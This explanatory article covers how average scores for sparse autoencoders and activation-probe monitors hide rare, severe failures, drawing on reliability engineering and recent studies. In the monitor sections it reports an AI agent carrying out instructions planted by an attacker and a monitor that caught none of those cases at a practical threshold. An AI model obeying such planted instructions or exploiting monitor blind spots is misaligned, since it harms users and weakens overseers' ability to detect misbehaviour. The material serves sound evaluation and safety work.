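# How Average Scores Hide Rare, Severe Failures in Interpretability Tools

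## What interpretability tools are scored on and what an average leaves out

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. In a mid-sized model, this list has a few thousand entries, and a single entry often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers build tools that rewrite activations in terms that are easier to understand.

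A popular interpretability tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Researchers mostly judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations on average across tokens, or by how well people or models can describe its components on average. These averages are often enough to compare two training recipes. They are less useful for catching a rare behavior in a model, because an SAE with a good average may still fail on the inputs where that behavior occurs.

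### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for each of many units, called latents. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the latents' directions. The latents and their directions form the dictionary, which usually has many more latents than the activation has entries. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of up to about 65,000 latents on activations with 2,304 entries for *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs.

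The hope is that each latent matches a feature, meaning a concept the model itself represents. Nothing in the training objective checks this. Training minimizes a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

averaged over a large sample of tokens. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error a sparser answer is worth. So the average is there from the start: the optimizer will accept a large error on a rare token if that buys a small improvement on enough common ones.

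In the basic design, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and $S$ is the sum of the strengths. Later designs enforce sparsity more directly.

- **TopK:** the SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token and zeroes the rest, the method that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, took to 16 million latents on GPT-4.
- **BatchTopK:** Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the largest strengths across a whole batch of tokens, $k$ per token on average, so that one token may use more latents than another.
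- **JumpReLU:** each latent has its own learned threshold and stays at zero below it, while the loss penalizes the number of active latents, a design that Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in *Jumping Ahead* (2024).

After training, a BatchTopK SAE switches to one fixed threshold for every latent. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this is because the latents active on an input should not depend on what else is in the batch.

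### The standard scores

**Explained variance** measures reconstruction. With $\bar{x}$ for the mean activation, it is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is a mean over tokens. A score of 1 is perfect. A score of 0 is what an evaluator would get by answering every token with $\bar{x}$, and a worse reconstruction than that gives a negative score. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use this formula, in which the two means come first and the division second. Other versions circulate under the same name. Some evaluation code divides each token's error by that token's own squared distance from the mean and averages the ratios afterwards. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to unit length before they compute any error. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents,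 Long Memory*, leave out the subtraction of $\bar{x}$ and point out that their figure is therefore a share of squared norm, the norm being the length of the activation vector.

**Mean L0** is the number of latents active on a token, averaged over tokens. For a TopK SAE, the average hides almost nothing because the design fixes the count. But in a single BatchTopK SAE, Bussmann and colleagues found some tokens with one active latent and others with more than 80.

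A third group of scores measures whether the reconstruction preserves the model's behavior. The evaluator runs the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and compares its next-token predictions with the originals. One measure is the rise in cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Another is the **KL divergence**, which compares the whole probability distribution before and after the substitution. Both are averaged over tokens. The change in cross-entropy can be negative on tokens where the substitution happens to help, so these gains can cancel the losses from rare failures on other tokens. This cannot happen with KL divergence because it is never negative.

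Evaluators often convert the cross-entropy into **loss recovered**,

$$\frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

with $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the model's ordinary loss, $H^{*}$ for its loss with the reconstruction and $H_0$ for its loss when the evaluator sets the activation to zero. Zeroing an activation wrecks the model's predictions, so $H_0$ is very high and almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. Gao and colleagues give a striking case. Their largest SAE scored 98.2% on this scale, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place had only the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Some researchers replace the activation with its mean instead of zero, which changes $H_0$, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, warn against comparing scores across the two conventions.

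**Automated explanation scores** are averaged over latents rather than tokens. A language model reads passages where a latent fires and describes what activates it. A judge model then uses the description to predict which of fourteen sequences activate the latent. In SAEBench, ten of the fourteen are random, two contain the latent's strongest firings, and two come from a sample weighted toward strong firings. The latent's score is the judge's accuracy. The baseline is high, because a judge that always answered "inactive" would score 10/14, or about 0.71, on any latent that doesn't fire in the ten random sequences. The reported score is the mean over a sample of latents that excludes dead latents (those that never fire).

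**Single-latent probing** tests whether the dictionary has a latent for a concept that people chose beforehand, such as a profession in a biography or the language of a document. For each concept, Karvonen and colleagues take the latent whose mean strength differs most between positive and negative examples, fit a simple classifier on that latent alone, and measure its accuracy on unseen texts. They then average the accuracy across tasks. Gao and colleagues use a similar method on 61 tasks, recording the best result any latent achieves on each. In both versions, latents that aren't selected for any task, which are nearly all the latents in a large dictionary, don't affect the score.

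The sizes of these samples limit how rare a failure the score could register at all.

| Score | One case | Mean over | Sample | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | squared error on one token | tokens | up to 100,000 tokens | Delisle and Tan, on released SAEs |
| Mean L0 | active latents on one token | tokens | 32,000 sequences, about 4.1 million tokens | Karvonen and colleagues |
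| Loss recovered | loss on one predicted token | tokens | 3,200 sequences, about 410,000 tokens | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Explanation score | judge's accuracy on one latent | latents | 1,000 latents | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Single-latent probing | accuracy on one task | tasks | 35 tasks, 1,000 test texts each | Karvonen and colleagues |

Published figures may also be means over seeds, the random starting points from which researchers train several copies of the same SAE. Random sampling adds noise even when the SAE stays fixed, and Chanin measured this noise for SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Shi and colleagues report that, in Chanin's results, rerunning an evaluation on the same SAE gave a standard deviation of 0.2% of the mean for probing-based scores and 23% for one setting of a score based on how switching latents off affects classifiers. Averaging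 over seeds reduces that noise but does not correct a failure that every seed shares.

### How a bad minority disappears

Take an SAE with a normalized error of 0.20 on a typical token, where normalized error means the token's squared error divided by the variance of the activations, and assume that every token contributes equally to that variance. Explained variance is 0.80. Now let 0.1% of tokens have an error of 20. On those tokens the SAE does twenty times worse than if it had ignored its input and returned the mean activation. The average becomes

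$$0.999 \times 0.20 + 0.001 \times 20 = 0.2198$$

and explained variance falls to 0.78. In general the fall equals the share of bad tokens times the gap between their error and the typical one, so a milder failure vanishes into the rounding. If the SAE recovers nothing at all on the same 0.1% of tokens, for an error of 1, the score goes from 0.800 to 0.799.

A gap of 0.02 in explained variance would look normal, because ordinary design choices produce gaps of that size. Shi and colleagues cite the Matryoshka SAE, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one. On the model Gemma-2-2B, this design lost two percentage points of explained variance, but its latents less often failed to fire on cases they should have covered. A reader who sees 0.78 beside a competitor's 0.80 cannot tell whether the gap comes from a sensible trade like this or from a thousand badly reconstructed tokens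 in every million.

A failure on one token in a thousand is not rare for someone who works with whole texts. If failures occur independently, about 12% of 128-token passages contain at least one, and about 64% of 1,024-token passages do. Real failures probably cluster, so fewer passages would be affected, but each affected passage would contain more failures on average.

Averages hide failures even more when scores are bounded, because no single case can be bad enough to stand out. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sampled latents have explanations that score 0.50, no better than a coin toss, while the rest score 0.90. The mean is 0.88. Or suppose an SAE scores 95% on 34 of 35 probing tasks but has no latent for the concept in the last one, where it scores 50%. The missing concept lowers the mean by only a little over one percentage point, even though the SAE is useless to a user who cared about that concept.

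### How a minority can carry the score

Explained variance can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Squared error has no ceiling, and a token with a long activation vector counts for more than a token with a short one. If a share $p$ of tokens has $r$ times the usual norm, those tokens hold

$$\frac{p\,r^2}{p\,r^2 + (1 - p)}$$

of the total squared norm. For 1% of tokens at 50 times the usual norm, that is $25 / 25.99$, or about 96%. An SAE could rebuild those tokens perfectly, return zero for the other 99%, and still score about 0.96 on the version of explained variance that uses squared norms. Subtracting the mean activation first barely helps. Even if all the large activations point the same way and the others average to zero, the total shrinks only from 25.99 to 25.74 and the score stays at 0.96. What does change the result is the order of averaging and dividing. If the evaluator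 divides each token's error by that token's own squared norm and averages afterwards, the same SAE scores 0.01.

Numbers like these are realistic for language models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studies massive activations, in which a few tokens have extreme values in a few entries of the activation, and their activations stay nearly constant from layer to layer. According to Cagnetta and Acevedo, these tokens, which include the first token of every text, have norms ten to a hundred times those of other tokens. Because the norm is squared in the formula, one token in a thousand holds 9% of the total at ten times the usual norm and 91% at a hundred times.

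When Delisle and Tan removed the 0.82% of tokens with the largest norms, explained variance for one released SAE on the model Qwen3-8B fell from 0.93 to 0.72. They also show that a single direction can dominate the score. If one direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost exactly, the proportional error on everything else is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported error, or 100 times when $w = 0.99$.

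Large activations can inflate an SAE's score, but the SAE can also reconstruct them poorly. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the SAEs they used did poorly on massive activations, and that in some layers of Qwen3-8B a handful of tokens with these activations accounted for essentially all of the error. The interpretability company Goodfire found a related problem when it trained SAEs with low-precision arithmetic. Storing the optimizer's running averages in fewer bits made the SAEs worse on rare inputs of unusual size but had little effect on the average case.

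The common remedy is to leave such tokens out. Cagnetta and Acevedo drop every token whose squared norm exceeds 20 times the layer's median, and SAEBench masks the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, because some SAEs were not trained on them. The filtered score represents ordinary tokens more fairly. But the SAE still processes the excluded tokens whenever someone uses it on a full text, so they need a separate score, reported alongside the filtered one.

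## Deciding what counts as a failure and how rare it must be

Before measuring the tail, which consists of the worst cases, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a case and what makes one bad. These decisions can affect the result more than the choice of tool does. For example, failures that occur on only a small share of tokens can still affect a large share of passages.

### Unit, threshold and population

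The unit for counting failures should be the thing the user relies on. This is a latent if the user suppresses one direction in a model, or an explanation, which may combine many latents, if the user reads an account of why the model refused a request. The failures in this table are examples, and other evaluators might reasonably define failures differently.

| Unit | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
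| Token | the reconstruction is worse than the mean activation would be |
| Latent | its description predicts where it fires no better than chance |
| Concept | no latent in the dictionary detects it |
| Explanation | its conclusion changes once someone corrects a misleading latent |
| Circuit (a subset of components claimed to carry out one task) | the components do not reproduce the model's answer on a prompt from that task |
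| Training run | the dictionary lacks a latent that runs from other seeds all contain |

A token's error has a natural threshold at 1, where the SAE does no better than predicting the mean activation. Most other thresholds require judgment, and an evaluator who picks one after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the tool look good. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a standard for military equipment, requires contractors to define failure in terms of performance parameters and allowable limits. Contractors should record these ground rules before the analysis starts wherever possible and must document any later additions separately.

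A failure rate also depends on the population of inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another. The same problem arises if researchers score an SAE on web text and then use it on code or AI agent transcripts.

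### When an average is the right summary

An average suits uses in which losses add up, so that many good cases can make up for a bad one. Exploratory research comes close to this. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between using SAEs to discover unknown concepts and using them to act on known ones. In discovery, a researcher might use an SAE to find concepts that could predict clicks on news headlines, then test each candidate. A misleading latent wastes one test. If 5% of 1,000 candidates are misleading and each test takes an hour, the researcher loses 50 hours, whichever candidates they are. But if the researcher publishes a finding that rests on one latent, that latent needs its own check. The average also misses concepts the dictionary lacks, since those never appear among the candidates.

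Steering a model means changing its output, for example by raising the strength of a chosen latent while the model writes. An average over the whole dictionary is nearly useless for judging steering because the user depends on one latent. An average over prompts for that latent is more informative, provided it scores different kinds of failure separately. In one comparison that Peng and colleagues describe, a judge model scored each steered answer on fluency, relevance to the prompt and presence of the intended concept. Separate scores are useful because an answer can mention the intended concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and still be nonsense. The average is adequate for a writer who reads every draft and can discard the bad ones. A developer who releases the steered model to the public cannot discard bad answers this way, and so needs a separate limit on how often answers are incoherent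 or harmful.

An average score is the wrong summary for a monitor, which reads activations while the model is in use and raises an alarm when they resemble those of a dangerous behavior. Many monitors are probes, small classifiers trained on activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) says that probes began as diagnostic tools and that researchers later adapted them into safety monitors, in some cases using SAEs. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.999% of the time. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate produces about 1,000 false alarms for every dangerous conversation, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) warns that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable. The operator therefore needs to know what share of dangerous cases the monitor catches and at what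 false alarm rate.

The AUROC, a popular score for monitors, does not solve the problem of rarity. It is the probability that a random dangerous case gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half, so it averages over all such pairs, including pairs far from any threshold an operator would use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao (2026) tested a monitor on an AI agent that had read instructions planted by an attacker. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, yet at a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Gao treats this result as insufficiently supported because the test plan required at least 40 such cases, but a monitor that misses all 38 is still hard to defend. On two other benchmarks, Gao tested monitors that combined activations with observable information,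 and the higher AUROC came with the lower detection rate. With the same 5% allowance for false alarms, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% of the dangerous cases, while the one with an AUROC of 0.935 caught 72%.

### Ranking failures by severity

Engineers use **failure mode and effects analysis** (FMEA) to decide which failures to deal with first. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail, traces the effects up to the whole system, and records how an operator would notice. The Department of Defense grades severity by the worst consequence a failure could have, in four categories from unscheduled repair to death or the loss of an aircraft or ship. Where failure rates are unknown, it grades frequency in five levels, from failure modes that account for more than 20% of a part's total failure probability down to those that account for less than 0.1%.

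This method separates failures that count equally in an average. A latent for chemical weapons that never fires on requests in Korean and a latent for French cooking with a slightly narrow description would each count as one bad latent in a thousand. Failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. A computer can measure reconstruction error on every token, so a large error is easy to spot, but nothing flags a latent whose description is plausible and wrong. For failures that an operator cannot detect, the Department of Defense requires the analyst to consider what would happen if a second failure followed. This requirement suits monitoring because a blind spot in a monitor does no harm until the model misbehaves there.

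The car industry reduced the analysis to a single score, the risk priority number. Engineers ranked severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplied the ranks. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls this method "seriously flawed", partly because the ranks only give an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. In an example from Quality Digest (2020), a defect with ranks of 10, 8 and 3 can kill a customer and one with ranks of 3, 8 and 10 is a minor annoyance, yet both score 240. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, found that up to 24 combinations of ranks share one score and that 88% of the scale from 1 to 1,000 is empty. Adding the ranks makes sense if each rank is a step on a logarithmic scale, but then as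 many as 75 combinations share one total.

American and German carmakers have since replaced the number with a table of action priorities, as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. An evaluator of interpretability tools could likewise report the three separately and sort by severity first.

Multiplication is fine when the numbers are real quantities. The military standard has a quantitative version that works within one severity category at a time:

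$$C_m = \beta\,\alpha\,\lambda_p\,t$$

Here $\lambda_p$ is the part's failure rate, $\alpha$ is the share of its failures that occur in this way, $\beta$ is the probability that such a failure causes the loss in question, and $t$ is the operating time. A similar calculation works for a monitor. If one in 100,000 of ten million conversations is dangerous, the monitor misses 10% of the dangerous ones, and 5% of those misses lead to serious harm, the expected number of serious harms is $10^7 \times 10^{-5} \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. Each factor needs its own evidence, and the probability that a miss leads to serious harm is usually the hardest to estimate.

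### Percentile targets

Online services set explicit limits on how many requests may be slow, usually expressed as percentiles. The 99th percentile is the value that 99% of cases do not exceed. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its handbook on running reliable services, describes a system in which a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds and 5% of requests take 20 times as long. An operator who watched only the average would have missed large changes in the slow requests over the day.

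The handbook suggests setting several targets, such as 90% of calls within 1 millisecond, 99% within 10 and 99.9% within 100. Users with different needs can have different targets. It also advises teams to base targets on what users care about rather than on current performance. Missing a target occasionally is acceptable within an agreed allowance, called an error budget.

An evaluator could set targets of the same form for an SAE, such as a normalized error below 0.3 on 90% of tokens, below 0.6 on 99% and no higher than 1 on 99.9%, with code and prose tested separately. But a percentile doesn't show how large the errors beyond it are. An SAE with an error of 20 on exactly 0.1% of tokens could still meet all three targets, so the evaluator should add a measure of the worst cases, such as the mean error on the worst 0.1% of tokens.

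### From one latent to a whole explanation

A low failure rate in each part can produce a high failure rate in a system built from many parts. In *The Tail at Scale* (2013), the Google engineers Dean and Barroso consider a server that takes more than a second on one request in 100. If a search needs answers from 100 such servers, 63% of searches take more than a second. Even if only one request in 10,000 is slow, a search that needs 2,000 servers is slow almost one time in five. Dean and Barroso measured a similar effect in a real Google service, where the 99th-percentile response time was 10 milliseconds for a single server and 140 milliseconds for the full set of answers.

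Engineers call this spreading of one request over many servers fan-out. If each of $n$ parts fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The same arithmetic applies to latents. If 1% of latents are misleading and an explanation uses 100 of them, the chance that at least one is misleading is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Gao applies the formula to false alarms from monitors. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a task with ten checks has about a 40% chance of at least one.

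The 1% has to apply to the latents that explanations use. Researchers tend to pick latents that fire strongly or have large effects, and these may be misleading more or less often than the rest of the dictionary. If 3% of the chosen latents are misleading, the 63% rises to 95%.

Shared causes also change the figure, which could be anywhere from 1% to 100% if we don't assume independence. An explanation contains one misleading latent on average in every version of this example, but shared causes affect how the misleading latents are distributed across explanations. Suppose latents come in families of ten that are either all sound or all misleading, and each explanation uses ten whole families. The chance of at least one misleading latent falls to $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%, but an affected explanation typically contains ten. Or suppose all the misleading latents concern medicine, which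 accounts for a tenth of the latents and a tenth of the explanations. Then 10% of medical latents are misleading, and almost every medical explanation contains at least one, while explanations on other subjects contain none. The overall figure is again about 10%, which greatly understates the risk for a doctor who relies on medical explanations.

An evaluator who starts from a target failure rate doesn't need to know whether failures are independent. If no more than one in 2,000 of the latents used is misleading, at most 5% of explanations will contain a misleading latent. This holds however the failures are related, because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed $np$, and knowing that they were independent would barely loosen the requirement.

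Shared causes of failure do more damage when one tool is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Dean and Barroso describe sending a second copy of a slow request to another server, which in one test cut the 99.9th percentile from 1,800 milliseconds to 74 with only 2% more requests. They warn that this works only if the cause of the delay does not affect both servers. Running the same SAE again on the same activation gives the same error, so the backup has to be a different tool. If two tools each fail on 1% of explanations independently, both fail on 0.01%. But suppose a tenth of explanations are medical, and each tool fails on 10% of those and on nothing else. Each tool still fails on 1% overall, but both fail on 0.1%, ten times as often, even if their failures within medicine are independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in software, where separately written versions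 of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

A search that waits for every server is as slow as the slowest one, but an explanation's conclusion can still be right if a latent that plays a minor part in it is misleading. The 63% is the chance that an explanation contains a misleading latent, and the chance that its conclusion is wrong may be much lower. An evaluator has to test whole explanations to measure that second chance.

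### What testing can establish

For some uses the tolerable failure rate is so low that no realistic test could confirm it. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. This is less extreme than it sounds, since it gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But suppose a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and the evaluator has no other evidence about it. The probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is then

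$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

so the chance of lasting another $t_0$ hours is only one half. To be even that confident about the next billion hours, the evaluator would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Classical confidence bounds for a test without failures generally agree to within a factor of ten.

Fixing each failure as it appears also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the estimated mean time to failure by less than a factor of four. Other evidence, such as a good record with similar products, helps only modestly unless it is very strong. One option is to design the larger system so that it does not depend on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines of the time did this by assuming that safety-critical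 software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. A developer could likewise assume a minimum failure rate for a monitor, whatever its test results, and add other safeguards.

Learned latents differ from hardware and conventional software in ways that affect these lessons. A failure rate per hour makes sense for hardware because it wears out, but a trained SAE does not, and its failure rate depends on the mix of inputs it receives. Software is similar, and the military standard for FMEA explicitly excludes it. But a program usually has a specification that defines the correct output. A latent has no specification because training produced it and someone described it afterwards. When a latent doesn't match its description, an evaluator can sometimes fix the failure by rewriting the description. FMEA also begins by treating each failure as the only one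 in the system. This fits an SAE poorly because its latents reconstruct an activation together, and one can partly compensate for another's error.

Some differences between software and SAEs help the evaluator. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software fails because of specific combinations of events rather than too much of an identifiable stress, so engineers cannot test a program under extra stress and infer that it is safe under normal use. Reconstruction error, by contrast, varies by degree, and in some SAEs it is much larger on activations with unusually large norms. Tokens with moderately large errors may therefore help evaluators predict the worst errors, although a concept missing from the dictionary might not give any such warning.

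Some failures are also much easier to test for than others. A computer can measure reconstruction error on a billion tokens without human help, which is enough to measure a failure rate of one in a million. Confirmed examples of dangerous behavior are scarce. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi, 2026) found that adding many harmless examples generally helps when only one to ten examples of misbehavior are available for training a probe. But harmless examples can't be used to measure how often the probe misses misbehavior, and a probe that misses 10% of cases would still detect ten in a row about a third of the time.

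## Breaking reconstruction error down by type of input

An evaluator can compute an SAE's reconstruction error on millions of tokens and see which ones it reconstructs badly. Most evaluation code already computes the error on every token but keeps only the mean. Two recent studies also reported results for specific groups of tokens. In the first, a change to the training method barely changed the standard benchmark score but multiplied the error on the first token of a text by 23. In the second, an SAE with an ordinary overall score of 0.770 scored −184 on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, although these two figures are hard to reconcile.

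### Recording and slicing the errors

For each token, the evaluator should store the squared error, the norms of the activation and its reconstruction, the angle between them, and the number of active latents. Each record should also include the token, its position, and its source document. For 100 million tokens, these records take up a few gigabytes, far less than the activations.

The next step is to divide the tokens into slices, groups that share a stated property. Norm is the most useful property to start with. The slices should be narrow at the top, such as the highest 1% and 0.1%, because massive activations are so rare that a wider slice would mix them with ordinary tokens. Position in the text comes next, with the first token in its own slice.

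Token position is not a reliable substitute for activation norm when grouping inputs. Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance lies along the single direction in which activations vary most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell from 97% to 3% when they left out the first position, so nearly all the extreme activations were there. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it stayed at 99.7%, so dropping the first token would not remove the problem in that model.

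Other useful slices are token classes (special markers, punctuation, digits, rare words) and domains (prose, code, other languages, agent transcripts). Reading the few hundred tokens with the highest error may suggest more. The evaluator should then test any slice found this way on fresh text, since every sample has some group of tokens with high error by chance.

If the slices don't overlap and together cover every token, their errors add up to the overall score:

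$$1 - \text{explained variance} = \sum_s p_s\,\frac{m_s}{V}$$

Here $p_s$ is a slice's share of the tokens, $m_s$ is its mean squared error, and $V$ is the variance of all the activations. No term can be negative, so no slice can contribute more than the total. If explained variance is 0.80, for example, a slice with 1% of the tokens cannot have a mean squared error above $20V$. The evaluator can also check that the contributions add up to the total. If they don't, the overall score and the slice scores must come from different tokens or different formulas.

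Some researchers give each slice its own explained variance, $1 - m_s/V_s$, where $V_s$ is the variance within the slice. This measures how well the SAE captures the differences among the slice's tokens, and it can be very negative when those tokens have nearly identical activations. If $V_s$ is 1% of $V$ and $m_s$ is half of $V$, the slice scores −49, even though its error is only half of what predicting the mean activation would give on a typical token.

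A large error in a slice may only mean that the slice is hard to reconstruct. To find out, the evaluator can run a reference SAE on the same tokens. In this invented example, errors are multiples of $V$.

| Slice | Share of tokens | Error | Reference SAE's error | Share of total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a text | 0.1% | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| Code | 10% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 18% |
| Everything else | 89.9% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 73% |
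| All tokens | 100% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 100% |

The SAE's error on code is more than twice its error on ordinary text, but the reference SAE does hardly any better on code. On first tokens, the SAE's error is ten times the reference's, yet this lowers the overall score only from 0.80 to 0.78.

### Low-precision training and the first token

Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, an undated web article, tests whether SAEs get worse when the numbers used in training are stored with fewer bits. The usual training algorithm, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses them to set the size of each update. These averages, called the optimizer state, take up a lot of memory. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit optimizer state, an SAE with 262,144 latents needed 22 GiB to train instead of 50.

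Goodfire compared eleven recipes for training SAEs on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. The recipes varied the precision of the weights, the matrix multiplications and the optimizer state. In the main comparison, every SAE had 32,768 latents and trained on 500 million tokens.

Using 8-bit optimizer state barely changed scores on the standard benchmark, a set of 113 tasks in which a simple classifier predicts a label from at most five latents. Mean AUROC fell by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen, less than the variation between full-precision SAEs that differed only in random seed (0.0056 and 0.0040). There was also no clear loss on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity without disturbing the others. On the kinds of tokens used in training, explained variance fell from 0.815 to 0.806.

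On first tokens in Gemma, however, reconstruction error with 8-bit state was 23.46 times that of the full-precision SAE. The ratio was only slightly higher with 4-bit state, at 24.41, but reached 65.68 with an 8-bit floating-point format. With 16-bit state it was only 1.22, though that result comes from a single run.

The benchmark was too noisy to detect a change of 0.0027 AUROC, so there may still be some loss on ordinary tasks. Two runs of the same configuration differed by 0.0084, mostly because of noise in fitting the classifiers. When Goodfire repeated the comparison with Matryoshka SAEs, whose scores vary much less between seeds, the same benchmark showed a loss of 0.0061. In those runs, the error on the large excluded tokens rose 42.81-fold. Goodfire could not extend the comparison to SAEs with learned thresholds, because 8-bit state also changed their sparsity.

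Goodfire deliberately left first tokens and special markers out of training, so the 23-fold gap partly measures distribution shift, meaning how an SAE behaves on inputs unlike its training data. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, also excludes the markers for the beginning and end of a text from its training data. When a user runs whole texts through an SAE trained with 8-bit state, the failure will occur in every text.

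Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to cause the failure. Goodfire also held out a class of tokens whose activations had about 0.78 times the ordinary norm. On these, all eleven recipes had between 0.94 and 1.24 times the full-precision error. So the failure appears on tokens that are both unfamiliar and large, although the norm does not determine its severity. First tokens had about 55 times the ordinary norm and 5.59 times the full-precision error in Qwen, compared with about 14 times the norm and 23.46 times the error in Gemma. None of these runs trained on the large tokens, so the study does not show whether 8-bit state would still increase the error of an SAE that had.

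Switching to stochastic rounding removed most of the extra error. Ordinary rounding moves a number to the nearest value the format can store, so a running average that should change slightly may not change at all. Stochastic rounding chooses randomly between the two neighboring values, with the nearer one more likely, so small changes are preserved on average. It reduced the error on Gemma's first tokens from 23.46 to 2.10 times that of full precision, with no extra memory and about 1.6% more time per step.

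The study also shows why the reference SAE has to match the SAE being tested in everything except the change under test. Goodfire trained twelve SAEs that all used 8-bit state and differed only in dictionary size and amount of training. Their benchmark scores stayed between 0.7747 and 0.7918, but the ratio of their error on the large held-out tokens to their error on ordinary tokens ranged from 8 to 5,508. This ratio tended to grow with both dictionary size and training. It also rose in full-precision SAEs, from 2.77 to 17.34, when the dictionary grew from 32,768 latents to 131,072. An evaluator who compared a large low-precision SAE with a small full-precision one would have mistaken an effect of dictionary size for an effect of precision.

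### An overall score of 0.770 and a slice at −184

*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) studies how SAEs treat tokens with large norms. A standard encoder scores each latent with an inner product, which multiplies the activation's norm by how closely its direction matches the latent's. If two tokens' activations point the same way but one is 50 times as long, every latent's score on that token is 50 times as large.

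This matters for BatchTopK SAEs, the design they used. During training, tokens with large activation norms can take more than their share of the batch's active latents. After training, even a poorly matched latent can pass the fixed threshold if the token's norm is very large. The reconstruction then includes too many directions, each weighted too strongly.

Naihin and Stambler replaced the inner product with a score proportional to

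$$\lVert x \rVert^{a} \cos(x, w_i)$$

where $w_i$ is latent $i$'s encoder direction and $a$ is a learned exponent. Setting $a = 1$ gives back the inner product, and $a = 0$ ignores the norm. Training settled at about 0.26 when all latents shared one exponent and at a mean of 0.08 when each had its own. The SAEs had 65,536 latents and trained on 500 million tokens from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. For each quarter of tokens, ranked by norm, the researchers calculated explained variance.

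| Tokens | Standard SAE | Cosine SAE, shared exponent | Cosine SAE, own exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter by norm | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.733 |
| Second quarter | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.762 |
| Third quarter | 0.778 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| Highest quarter | −183.5 | 0.329 | 0.252 |
| Overall score | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |

In the highest quarter, the standard SAE's reconstructions had 9.5 times the norm of the activations. An SAE that the SAEBench team had trained independently scored −136 on the same slice. A single faulty training run is therefore unlikely to be the cause, although a problem in the slicing code would have affected both SAEs.

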